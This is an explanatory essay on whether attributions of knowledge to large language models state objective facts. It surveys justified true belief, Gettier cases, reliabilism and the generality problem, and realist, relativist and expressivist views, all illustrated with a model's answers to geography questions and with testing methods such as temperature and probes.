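# Whether what an AI system knows is an objective fact, and how a developer can check its knowledge claims either way

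## What is being asked when someone says a model knows something

Metaepistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what people are doing when they say that someone knows something, and whether any objective fact makes the statement true. Philosophers have mostly discussed these questions with humans in mind. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are a new kind of case, because the people who build and test them often describe their results in terms of what a model knows.

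Suppose someone asks a chatbot what country is south of Rwanda, it replies "Burundi", and the developer writes in a test report that the model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A statement of this form, that someone or something knows that p, is a knowledge attribution. The example resembles one in Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), where Alice puts the question to Bob, who is often wrong about such things, checks his answer with a chatbot, and remarks that Bob and the chatbot both knew. Shanahan considers the remark harmless as everyday shorthand but denies that the chatbot "really" knows. Researchers still disagree about the right word. According to a review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), some have coined terms like "instrumental knowledge" to distinguish a model's abilities from human cognitive states, and others have gone further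 and said that models "don't know anything" in the human sense.

The developer's sentence combines three questions. The truth question is whether Burundi is south of Rwanda, which we can check on a map without examining the model. The state question is whether the model has some state that holds the answer. A right answer alone doesn't show that it does, since a coin toss can also give one without the coin having stored it. The knowledge question is whether holding the answer, if the model does, amounts to knowing it.

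Philosophers who argue over whether knowledge is objective mostly disagree about the knowledge question, and they agree about the geography. Idealists, who think there is no world outside minds, would say that even the geography depends on minds, but few epistemologists now take that view. The state question falls between the geographical question and the knowledge question. It looks like an ordinary empirical question about a machine, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) mentions the possibility that language models are so unlike existing minds that no determinate fact settles how our mental concepts apply to them.

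### How a language model produces an answer

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and spreads the rest over other words. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next token. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the most likely next token is "Charles", followed by "Darwin". A model can answer questions because answers are likely to follow questions in the text it was trained on.

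Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into probabilities. A prompt does not alter them. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, each prompt changes the context and the activations, which are the temporary pattern of numbers inside the network while it processes the text. This distinction matters for the state question because "the model holds the answer" could be a claim about the weights or about the activations.

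The developer also chooses a setting called temperature, which controls how far the sampling step strays from the likeliest token. The network gives each token *w* a score *s(w)*, and a temperature *T* turns the scores into probabilities. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of course slides, gives the standard formula:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

The sum runs over all the tokens, but suppose for simplicity that there are only two, "Burundi" (the right answer) with a score of 2 and "Tanzania" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, "Burundi" has a probability of about 88%. At 2 it falls to 73%, and at 0.5 it rises to 98%. Higher temperatures move probability towards rare tokens, as Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) note in *Text Generation*. With the same weights and scores, then, the model gives the wrong country about one time in eight, one time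 in four or one time in fifty, depending on the temperature. If the program always takes the top token (greedy decoding), it never gives the wrong country. A single reply, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence of what the model knows.

A tester can therefore look at the answer itself, the probability the model assigned to the answer's tokens, or the confidence the model states when asked how sure it is. Stated confidence, such as "90 percent", is more generated text and need not match the token probabilities. Whether it tracks anything is an open question. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites one study in which models could often estimate how likely their answers were to be correct, and another in which their reported confidence broke basic axioms of probability.

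Finally, researchers can read a model's internal activity with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations. In a well-known case described by Goldstein and Levinstein, Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board. They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the state of the board could be read from the activations.

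### Whether the model holds the answer

Being able to get information from something doesn't show that it believes anything. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is too quick to conclude that a model has beliefs because it can name the capital of France, even though it seems to know the answer and knowing requires believing. A person can learn from a dictionary, or learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but both only carry information. The dictionary knows nothing, and it would be odd to credit the snow with knowledge.

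Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state is a belief because truth is its standard of correctness. Imagining that you are head chef at a French restaurant is not defective just because it is false, but believing it would be. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text do their job if they help it predict, and a false but simpler picture of the world would do that job equally well if it predicted equally well. So even if these states represent the world, they are not beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues add that the argument may not apply to the chatbots people use. Developers train these further on human ratings, and where the raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what the internal states are for.

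This argument rests on what training selects for. One could doubt that a standard of correctness distinguishes belief, or that raters reward truth rather than what looks true to them. For Shanahan, a bare model may "store" or "encode" knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but belief requires some means of checking words against the world, which only a whole system could have. In Shanahan's view, the simple chatbots of 2022 had no such means, though the argument allows that systems that do more than converse might.

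Other researchers want a test they can run. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioural definition close to that of the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: a model believes that P if it consistently outputs P, or text to the same effect, when asked directly. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), look for an internal representation that meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence between related sentences, uniformity across subject areas, and use, meaning that the model's behaviour draws on it. The developer with the Burundi result has met neither standard. Schwitzgebel's would require asking the question many times in different words, and Herrmann and Levinstein's would require access to the activations. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to discuss a model's beliefs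 without settling whether they are genuine. The term is unrelated to quasi-realism, which is a view about what knowledge attributions mean.

### From holding an answer to knowing it

Suppose the model does hold the answer, in whatever sense one prefers. The usual starting point for asking whether it knows the answer is the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes this analysis as saying that a person knows a proposition p exactly when p is true, the person believes p, and the belief is justified.

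The truth condition is needed because "know" is factive, meaning that people can know only what is true. Nobody knows that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 election, however sure they are, because she did not win it. The justification condition excludes beliefs that are true by luck. If William flips a coin and is confident, for no reason, that it will land tails, he does not know that it will, even if it does.

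Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified, and the choice of view affects how to test a model. Internalists say that justification depends wholly on the subject's internal states, such as the evidence the subject has. Process reliabilists say that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. A reliabilist could get quite direct evidence by asking a model a thousand geography questions and counting the right answers. An internalist would still want to know what in the model supports each answer. Machine learning researchers have begun to borrow the framework. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) examines the belief condition by testing how evidence affects a model's confidence. Confidence was high when the evidence was relevant to the question and low when it was irrelevant.

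Few epistemologists now think the three conditions are enough, because of a three-page paper, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963). In its first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realizing it. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know it, because the coins that make it true are in his own pocket, which he never checked.

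A model could similarly learn its geography from a generally reliable reference work in which one table mistakenly lists each country's alphabetically first neighbour as its southern neighbour. For Rwanda, that is Burundi. The answer is true, the model holds it, and the source is generally good, but the answer is right by accident. Repeating the question about Rwanda would never reveal this, but asking about Uganda would, because the table would give the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which lies to the west.

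People often use "know" less strictly in ordinary speech. A teacher asked how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may count everyone who answers "Vienna", regardless of how they came by the answer. Some philosophers conclude that "know" has a lightweight sense that requires only true belief, while others call this loose talk. Someone who counts a model's right answers and reports the total as what the model knows is using the word in roughly this way.

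Colin Radford described another well-known case, one that divides people's intuitions. Albert, in a history quiz, says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He thinks he is guessing, but he gets most of the other questions right too, because he once learned the material and never forgot it. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some reply that he believes it tacitly, others that he lacks justification and so does not know it. A model that repeatedly generated "I'm not sure" followed by the correct date would raise the same difficulty.

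### Whether there is a fact about knowing

Two engineers might agree that a model's answer is true, that the model holds it, and that it came from a source with a known record of accuracy, yet disagree about whether the model knows it. Is there any further fact that could make one of them right?

An epistemic fact is a fact about the standing of a belief, such as that someone knows something or is justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaepistemology* (2022) defines minimal epistemic realism as the view that there are epistemic facts and that they do not depend on minds in any non-trivial way. On this view, whether you know that Paris is the capital of France does not depend on cultural consensus, approval or your own opinion of what you know. Two people who disagree about who knows what cannot both be right, and a person can believe that they know something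 and be mistaken. So a realist will say that at most one of the engineers is correct. The realist accepts that whether the model knows depends on what is going on in the model, but denies that it depends on what anyone thinks of the model. Much of mainstream epistemology takes this view for granted, and its defenders mostly argue against the alternatives.

Error theorists agree with realists that the developer's sentence is meant to state an epistemic fact, but they hold that there are no such facts. On their view, the sentence is false, and so is the claim that the developer knows where Rwanda is. Relativists think attributions of knowledge can be true, but only relative to something, such as the standards of a culture or of the person assessing the claim. A quizmaster and someone with money at stake on the answer might assess the developer's sentence differently without either being mistaken.

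Expressivists think that calling something knowledge is, at least in part, expressing an attitude towards it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaepistemology* lists approval, endorsement, trust and reliance among the candidates. The speaker expresses the attitude rather than reporting it, much as "hooray" expresses pleasure without describing it. On this view, the developer who writes that the model knows about Burundi is partly vouching for the answer, and the engineers who disagree are disagreeing about whether to vouch for it. An expressivist can still say that a model does not know. Even Shanahan, who denies that the chatbot "really" knows, adds in a footnote that by "really" he does not assume a metaphysical fact of the matter. For him, the issue is whether we still want to use "know" once we have learned more about how the chatbot works.

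Quasi-realism, developed by the philosopher Simon Blackburn, is a form of expressivism that tries to keep the realist's way of talking. It relies on a deflationary account of truth and facts, in which saying "it is true that the model knows" or "it is a fact that the model knows" commits the speaker to no more than saying "the model knows". A quasi-realist developer can therefore write that it is a fact that the model knows where Burundi is, and that anyone who says otherwise is wrong. A realist would write the same thing, so philosophers have had trouble saying what difference remains between the two views.

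## The case for objective facts about knowing

Realists and quasi-realists can both say it is a fact that a model knows where Burundi is. Some realists go further and claim a stronger authority for epistemic facts, such as that they bind every rational being or give people reasons for belief whatever they care about. Others say what knowing consists in, for instance that the answer is true and came from a process that is usually right. The second kind of claim is more useful to a developer because it describes something a tester can look for.

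### How much a realist has to claim

Under minimal realism, there could be several correct sets of standards for belief, and people might have no reason to care about any of them. Paul Boghossian's *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) defends a stronger position, absolutism about epistemic principles. These are general statements about when a type of belief is justified, such as that people may believe what they seem to see unless they have grounds for doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian holds that there is an objective fact about which principles are true, that a single set is correct and binds all rational agents, and that we can form justified beliefs about which principles it contains.

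Boghossian argues against the idea that science is just one of many equally valid ways of knowing the world. Refuting that idea would not establish absolutism, because there are weaker kinds of realism. Carter and McKenna discuss one in which epistemic principles are objective and knowable but differ between possible worlds. For example, believing whatever several independent witnesses report might be a good policy in our world but a bad one in a world of habitual liars. A developer only needs the principles to hold in this world, so they could be a realist without accepting everything Boghossian claims.

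In *The Normative Web* (2007), Terence Cuneo holds that epistemic facts give categorical reasons. If you have compelling evidence that p, you have a reason to believe p even if you don't care about believing truths. James Lenman's review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives a version of one of Cuneo's examples. A person wants always to believe the worst of a neighbour, but sees the neighbour rescue some children from a fire and can't help concluding that the neighbour is brave. The belief goes against the person's goal but is still justified, so its justification does not seem to depend on what the person wants.

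One can accept minimal realism but reject this claim about reasons. Whether a bridge can carry forty tonnes is an objective fact, but it gives nobody a reason to drive across unless they want to get to the other side. Facts about what a model knows could also be objective and give reasons only to people with relevant goals.

Epistemologists tend to take realism for granted because of the kind of question they ask. Richard Feldman and Alvin Goldman argued for decades over whether internalism about justification is correct, and that debate seems to make sense only if there is a fact about which side is right. This is a weak argument for realism, because people can share a false assumption, and a quasi-realist would say that Feldman and Goldman could have the same debate even if realism were false.

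### Cuneo's parity argument

Cuneo's book is mainly a defence of moral realism, and epistemic facts come in as a premise:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. Therefore there are moral facts (from 1 and 2).
4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is correct.
5. Therefore moral realism is correct (from 3 and 4).

Premise 1 rests on a comparison between moral and epistemic facts. Philosophers who reject moral facts object that such facts would have to motivate people, bind them regardless of their desires, depend on ordinary facts in some unexplained way, fit badly into a scientific picture of the world, explain little else, and attract endless disagreement. Cuneo replies that epistemic facts have all these features if moral facts do. This is hardest to believe about motivation and disagreement. People don't choose their beliefs,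 so it sounds odd to say that a reason motivates a belief, and they seem to disagree less about evidence than about morality. Cuneo answers that epistemic reasons also bear on what we intend to do, and that moral disputes are often partly disputes about what to believe, for instance about human nature or religion.

Cuneo defends premise 2 mostly by arguing that denying it has very bad consequences. In the 3:16 AM interview *Normative Webs, Thomas Reid and Liturgy*, he says that anti-realists would have to deny, for example, that any belief could be irrational or justified. He also accuses some anti-realists of holding self-defeating views. He defends premise 4 only briefly in the book, and it doesn't affect any question about what models know.

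An unwelcome consequence is a good reason to look for alternatives to a view, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Quasi-realists also hope to avoid the consequence, since they still call beliefs irrational. Anyone who is surer that there are no moral facts than that there are epistemic facts can also use premise 1 to reach the opposite conclusion. Jonas Olson, for example, argues first that there are no moral facts and then, by parity, that there are no epistemic facts either.

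### What the fact might consist in

Reductionists identify epistemic facts with facts that we can state without words like "justified" or "ought". This view helps explain why two cases that are alike in every relevant natural respect must also be alike epistemically, a requirement that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls epistemic supervenience. Suppose two copies of a model have the same weights and training history, and give the same answer to the same question in the same circumstances. It would be absurd to say that only one of them knows the answer. If knowing consists in ordinary facts about the model and its surroundings, we should expect that either both copies know it or neither does.

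The best-known reductive account is process reliabilism, which Goldman proposed in 1979. It judges a belief by how often the process that produced it gets things right, so a model need not be able to defend its answer. That frequency doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the process, so reliabilism fits well with realism, although it doesn't specify how reliable a process must be.

A harder difficulty is that a single answer belongs to many classes, and the process can have a different reliability in each. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Suppose a developer puts 2,000 geography questions to a model that always takes the likeliest token. It gets 1,920 right, or 96%. A hundred of the questions are about small Pacific islands, and it gets 61 of those right. One of the hundred asks for the capital of Tuvalu, and the model correctly answers "Funafuti". The numbers are invented:

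| Class that includes the Tuvalu answer | Questions | Right | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 2,000 | 1,920 | 96% |
| Small Pacific islands | 100 | 61 | 61% |
| Capitals of small Pacific islands | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| This question in these exact words | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If knowing requires 95% reliability, the model knows the capital of Tuvalu when we class the answer as geography but not when we class it as a fact about small islands. The model passes on geography overall despite its weakness on islands because they make up only a twentieth of the test, and it gets 1,859 of the other 1,900 questions right, or about 98%. Choosing the narrowest class, the exact wording of the question, doesn't help either. The model always gives the same answer to the same words, so its reliability there is either 100% or 0%. Every right answer would then count as reliable, however lucky, and requiring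 justification would add nothing to requiring truth.

A realist can reply that the right class is the one that matches the mechanism the model used. If the model recalls Tuvalu's capital in the same way as France's, the figure for geography is the relevant one. If it falls back on a plausible Polynesian name, the figure for the islands is closer. Researchers could investigate which mechanism the model used, but they can also describe a mechanism more or less broadly, so the problem of choosing a class may return. A realist could instead keep dividing a class as long as the division changes the reliability. That rules out geography, because separating the islands gives reliabilities of 98% and 61%. But with a model that never varies its answers, we could go on dividing until each class held only right answers or only wrong ones.

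Every figure in the table is objective. But the tester seems to choose which one matters, and if that choice decides whether the model knows, then knowing depends partly on the tester's interests, which is a problem for realism. Contextualists would say that the standard for "knows" varies between conversations, much as the standard for "tall" does. A realist can accept that, because it is a view about what the word means. But then the developer's sentence states no definite fact until we know which class the developer had in mind.

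In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick argues that knowledge depends on whether a belief would change with the facts. Roughly, you know that p if p is true, you believe it, you would not believe it if it were false, and you would still believe it if circumstances were slightly different and it remained true. The third condition is called sensitivity, and applying it to a model requires thinking about training. If Burundi were not south of Rwanda, maps and articles would have been different, and the model would presumably have learned something else. But suppose a model without access to the news correctly names a country's prime minister. If that answer were false, it would most likely be because the prime minister had recently resigned, and the model would have given the same name anyway, so the answer is not sensitive. The model would fail the fourth condition if its answer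 changed whenever a user reworded the question.

Nozick accepted an awkward consequence of sensitivity, which is that you can know one thing, know that it entails another, and not know the other. If Burundi is south of Rwanda, then the model's training text is not mistaken in saying so. But if the text were mistaken, the model would still believe it was correct. So the model could know that Burundi is south of Rwanda without knowing that its training text is right about this. Nozick's full account refers to the method behind a belief, so a version of the generality problem arises for it too.

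Hilary Kornblith treats knowledge as a natural kind, like water or gold, whose nature we discover by studying examples. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), he looks at how biologists explain animal behaviour and concludes that knowledge is true belief from reliable processes that help animals meet their needs. A model would know something in this sense only if its states belonged to the same kind as the animals' states. A language model has no biological needs, so it might have something that resembles knowledge but behaves differently in important ways, as fool's gold resembles gold. Researchers would have to investigate, because our intuitions about the word "know" would not settle the question.

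Timothy Williamson denies that knowledge can be analysed into simpler parts. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he treats it as basic and uses it to explain other things, such as evidence, which he takes to be everything a person knows. If he is right, no set of test results would define knowing, but we could still ask whether crediting a model with knowledge explains its behaviour better than crediting it with true belief. Williamson's example is a burglar who ransacks a house all night because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had only believed it because of a false tip, he might have discovered his mistake and left. Similarly, if a model keeps its right answers under challenge and gives up its wrong ones, that is some evidence that it knows the right ones.

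### Whether a reduction leaves something out

G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that goodness cannot be defined in natural terms. A competent speaker can agree that something has any proposed natural property, such as being pleasant, and still sensibly ask whether it is good. The same seems true of justification. Someone can accept that a model's answer came from a process that is right 96% of the time and still ask whether the model is justified in believing it. If that question makes sense, then by Moore's reasoning justification must be more than reliability.

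Kornblith can reply that an open question shows only that we have two concepts, which may still pick out one thing. Before chemists established that water is H2O, people could sensibly ask whether it was. Heathwood (2018), in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity*, replies more boldly that in epistemology the question is not open. As a working definition, he proposes that a claim is reasonable for you to believe just when it is likely to be true given your evidence. Suppose Sally sees wet streets in the morning and says that it very probably rained, given everything she knows, but that it would not be reasonable for her to believe that it rained. To Heathwood she sounds confused about the word "reasonable", like someone who denies that a man is an uncle because his sister has only daughters. By contrast, someone who says that malicious pleasure is not good may be wrong,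 but does not sound confused about the word "good".

Heathwood concludes that epistemic facts reduce to descriptive ones but moral facts do not. This undermines the parity that Cuneo relies on. Heathwood says he does not welcome the result, because he is a moral realist and would have liked to use Cuneo's argument.

Critics have attacked the definitions. Richard Rowland challenges the proposal that a reason to believe something is a fact that makes it more probable. Being in your office today makes it more probable that you will die there today, but it hardly seems a reason to believe that you will. Heathwood thinks it is a reason, but a very weak one. In *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity*, Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou describe someone who walks past a sign without noticing its warning that the table in the next room is painted on the wall. Believing that the table is real seems reasonable,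 although the available evidence makes it improbable. Heathwood replies that a sign you haven't noticed is not part of your evidence.

These replies seem fair, but they concern reasonable belief rather than knowledge. The question "The answer is true and the process is reliable, but does the model know?" sounds much more open than Sally's remark, partly because of Gettier's cases.

Lenman is also drawn to reduction. When we say that A is a reason to believe B, he suggests, we often mean only that A raises the probability of B, given some background evidence e:

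P(B | A and e) > P(B | e)

Suppose a tester thinks "Funafuti" is 70% likely to be right, and 85% likely after the model has given the same answer to five different wordings of the question. The agreement is a reason to believe the answer because it raises the probability that the answer is right. Lenman imagines that a race of intelligent cows, and later a race of intelligent seals, discovers a book of facts about catching fish. The cows admire its accuracy, but the seals also start to use its terms to praise and advise. People treat facts about evidence the way the seals treat facts about fishing, because we all have an interest in getting things right. Lenman therefore stops short of a complete reduction. He thinks that calling something knowledge both describes it and endorses it.

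Olson remains an error theorist and denies that evidence gives anyone a reason regardless of their aims. But he can accept that if you want a true belief about where Burundi is, you have a reason to follow the evidence, because he takes such claims to be about which means serve which ends. So he would allow the developer to say that relying on the model is a good way to get true beliefs about geography.

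### Evolution and the reliability of our judgments

If epistemic facts are independent of our attitudes, we need some explanation of how we came to be right about them. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists about value have no good explanation of how our value judgments came to be right. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, since creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach would have left few descendants. If this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths, our judgments would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists could instead claim that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, but Street considers that bad science. A simpler explanation is that certain judgments led our ancestors to behave in ways that helped them reproduce, whether or not the judgments were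 true.

Street extended the argument to reasons for belief in *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009). She distinguishes the claim that some fact makes p more likely from the claim that it is therefore a reason to believe p. In her example, Ben accepts that the conditions on the moon make intelligent life there unlikely, but he treats only what is amusing as a reason for belief, and says that there is intelligent life on the moon. Street argues that Ben doesn't really believe this, because believing something involves treating signs of its truth as reasons. If so, nobody who has beliefs can be badly wrong about whether such signs are reasons, and she concludes that whether they are reasons depends on our attitudes. Selim Berker replies in a course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), that the example shows only that Ben has no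 belief about the moon. Someone who follows evidence in the normal way could still be persuaded, for example by bad philosophy, that signs of truth are not reasons, and would then be mistaken.

A realist who rejects Street's account of belief still faces the evolutionary dilemma. The usual reply is to find a third factor that explains both why a judgment was useful and why it is true. For example, past tigers are a good guide to future ones, which explains both why our ancestors did well to expect the next tiger to eat meat and why past tigers give us a reason to expect it. Street objects that this reply assumes the kind of judgment in question. In a handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), Berker answers that we cannot check perception or induction without relying on them either, so if the objection is fatal, it leads to scepticism about nearly everything and is no special problem for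 normative facts. In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* (2014), Berker concludes that the evolutionary origins of our judgments tell us little about which theory of normativity is correct. Evers, in *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015), likewise finds neither side of Street's dilemma very threatening to epistemic realists.

The third-factor reply is more convincing about evidence than about morality, because it is easier to see how being right about tigers helps an animal survive. Reductionists can go further and say that a reason for belief is just a fact that makes something more likely, so there was no extra truth for our ancestors to detect. Street would ask how we know this reduction is correct, and a reductionist would have to rely on arguments like Heathwood's.

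### Disagreement about who knows

Richard Rorty used the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine to suggest that justification depends on the standards a person accepts. Galileo relied on his telescope and Bellarmine on scripture. Each could defend his view by his own standards, and no neutral standard seemed able to decide between them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism*, Boghossian divides this kind of relativism into three claims: there are no absolute facts about justification, judgments about justification are relative to a system of principles, and there are many such systems, none more correct than the rest.

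Disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no fact. Galileo and Bellarmine disagreed about whether the earth moves, and it does. Boghossian adds that they shared most of their principles, since Bellarmine trusted his eyes about everyday things and relied on them to read scripture. Relativism also makes the dispute hard to understand. If Galileo means only that his view is justified by his system, and Bellarmine that his is justified by a different one, they can both be right and have nothing to argue about. John MacFarlane and Crispin Wright think this argument targets too weak a version of relativism, because a thoroughgoing relativist would say that the truth of "Galileo's belief is justified" itself varies with the standards of whoever assesses it. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021) conclude only that there is no absolute fact about which man proceeded more rationally. A minimal realist could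 accept this, but it is hard to reconcile with Boghossian's view that there is a single correct set of principles.

People may also disagree about who knows because they use the word differently. Suppose engineers at one company say "knows" only when a process is right at least 99% of the time, while engineers at another require only 90%. A model that is right 96% of the time knows by the second company's standard but not by the first's. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) discusses Williamson's answer to a similar example from Street, in which communities use "good" differently. Williamson says that both communities can be stating truths that do not depend on anyone's mind, but that these are different truths.

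Clarke-Doane accepts this but thinks it makes realism easy to establish and of little help in deciding what to do. Even if the engineers learned all the facts about both standards, they would still have to decide which to use when they release the model. Establishing what "knows" means in English doesn't help, since that is a fact about a word. Adding that they ought to use the 99% standard doesn't help either, because there will be some other standard, "ought*", by which they ought* to use 90%, and they would then have to choose between "ought" and "ought*". Clarke-Doane means this to apply to every kind of "ought", including the epistemic kind. He argues that the only people who avoid the difficulty are those who think a judgment about what we ought to do expresses a practical commitment rather than stating a fact.

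## What expressivists say a knowledge attribution does

Two engineers can agree on a model's test results and on what each engineer's standard for knowledge requires, yet still argue about whether the model knows where Burundi is. Expressivists hold that this argument need not be about any fact, because people's attitudes can conflict even when they agree on the facts.

### From contextualism to expressivism

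In *From Epistemic Expressivism to Epistemic Inferentialism*, Chrisman (2010) recalls that he argued for expressivism in 2007 because it kept the advantages of contextualism while avoiding two objections to it. Contextualism responds to the way people's judgments about knowledge seem to shift with the conversation. You would normally say you know that you are reading, but if someone asks how you can rule out that you are dreaming, you may feel you have to take it back. The usual view, invariantism, holds that "S knows that p" is true or false regardless of who says it. An invariantist therefore has to say that one of these judgments is wrong, and if the everyday one is wrong, we know very little.

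Contextualists such as Stewart Cohen and Keith DeRose say both judgments can be right, because the sentence makes different claims in the two conversations. *Not Expressivist Enough*, a paper that retraces Chrisman's argument, gives the contextualist meaning as "S is entitled by epistemic norms e to her true belief that p". An epistemic norm is a standard for when a belief is good enough. The context determines which norms e stands for, much as it determines whom "I" refers to. S can meet everyday norms but fail the much stricter ones of a sceptical conversation.

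Chrisman objected that contextualism gets some disagreements wrong. Take the engineers' two standards again: Ana requires 90% reliability for knowledge, Bill requires 99%, and the model, which correctly answers "Burundi", is right 96% of the time. (Suppose also that the model has beliefs.)

1. Ana says that the model knows, and Bill says that it doesn't.
2. According to contextualism, Ana means that the 90% standard entitles the model to its true belief, and Bill means that the 99% standard does not.
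3. Both claims are true. Once Ana and Bill have stated their standards, each can accept what the other said.
4. So they should now conclude that they never disagreed.
5. But people in this position often go on arguing. Bill may reply, "Fine, it knows by your standard, but does it know?"

An expressivist says that Ana's sentence expresses both her belief that the model is entitled to its answer under the 90% standard and her acceptance of that standard. Bill shares the belief but doesn't accept the standard. *Not Expressivist Enough* compares this to a conflict over football in which you and I agree about how dangerous the game is, but I want to play and you want me not to. Ana and Bill still disagree after stating their standards, because neither has persuaded the other to adopt a different one.

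Ana and Bill really disagree only if their attitudes compete. Someone who wants tea doesn't disagree with someone who wants coffee. Ana and Bill's attitudes compete if they have to decide together whether to release the model. If each were only setting a standard for a separate product, it would be less obvious that they disagreed.

A contextualist can also explain why the argument continues. Ana and Bill may now be arguing about which standard to use, or about what "knows" ought to mean. McKenna suggests on behalf of contextualism that knowledge attributions serve to recommend good informants, so Ana and Bill are making conflicting recommendations. This is close to expressivism. The only remaining difference may be whether recommending is part of what the sentence means or something people do with it.

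Invariantist realists also think that Ana and Bill really disagree, since they hold that at most one of them is right. So the case favours expressivism over contextualism but not over realism. Against realism, expressivists rely more on metaphysics. Chrisman notes that epistemic facts, if they give people reasons, are as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as moral facts are, and that a view that doesn't need such facts avoids the difficulty. A reductionist like Heathwood would reply that epistemic facts pose no such difficulty.

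### What attitude the speaker expresses

Mark Heller gives the shortest account of the attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in 1999 that "knowledge" is our word for saying that someone's epistemic condition is "good enough". Ana and Bill can agree about the model's epistemic condition while only Ana calls it good enough. Heller's phrase leaves open what the condition must be good enough for, and other expressivists have given different answers.

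As Carter and Chrisman (2011) explain in *Is Epistemic Expressivism Incompatible with Inquiry?*, Hartry Field thinks that when we judge whether a belief is justified enough for knowledge, we weigh competing standards for methods of forming beliefs, including reliability and power. Roughly, a method is reliable if its answers are usually right, and powerful if it answers a lot of questions. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right when set to answer everything. When set to answer only if it is confident, it attempts 500 and gets 490 right. The cautious setting is more reliable, at 98% against 90%, but it gives 410 fewer right answers. If each wrong answer cancels out k right ones, the first setting scores 900 − 100k and the cautious one 490 − 10k, so the cautious one is better when k is more than about 4.6. In these terms, Field claims that there is no fact about what k should be,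 and that choosing it means adopting a policy.

Field first made this claim about a priori justification, which doesn't depend on observation. In *Epistemology without metaphysics* (2009), he extends it to justification in general. He allows that some policies are better than others, but only relative to people's goals, and he doubts that there is a best one. On the rival view, as he describes it, beliefs contain some amount of "justificatory fluid", which we could measure with a dipstick. He is inclined to treat knowledge like justification but says less about it. In *Epistemology from an Evaluativist Perspective* (2018), he argues that accepting his view should change how people do epistemology, for instance how they respond to sceptics. Carter and Chrisman, by contrast, present expressivism as neutral on such questions.

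In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Allan Gibbard argues that calling something knowledge expresses a plan. Duval and Côté-Bouchard (2023), in *The Motivation Problem of Epistemic Expressivists*, give the example of someone who says that Mary knows it is raining. On Gibbard's account, the speaker expresses a plan to rely on Mary's judgment about the rain when making their own decisions. This is a contingency plan, so it can cover situations that may never arise. A developer who does not intend to visit Rwanda can still plan to trust the model about Rwanda's neighbours if the question ever comes up. Gibbard calls the concept of knowledge "plan-laden" because people who agree on all the plain facts can still disagree about who knows.

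Gibbard's theory is pure, meaning that the attribution expresses only a plan or some other desire-like state. Mixed theories, which philosophers also call ecumenical, add an ordinary belief. Chrisman's 2007 theory is mixed. On his account, someone who says that S knows that p expresses:

- a belief with the content "S is entitled by norms e to her true belief that p"; and
- acceptance of the norms e.

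The first part is what contextualists think the whole sentence means. Chrisman counts it as purely factual, although *Not Expressivist Enough* argues that even saying that S believes something partly expresses an attitude.

Michael Ridge's mixed theory, also from 2007, is about procedures. The speaker expresses:

- "[e]pistemic endorsement of certain procedures for deciding what to believe"; and
- the belief that what causally regulates S's judgment that p is either those procedures, or others close enough to them where p is concerned, or more fully informed successors to them.

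If Mary looked out of the window and saw raindrops, the speaker endorses forming beliefs about rain that way and believes that Mary did so. The alternatives in the second part cover people who don't do exactly what the speaker would do. For example, a forecaster might detect the rain on a radar image that the speaker can't read. The speaker doesn't use her procedure but might endorse it if they knew more, so they can still say that she knows that it is raining.

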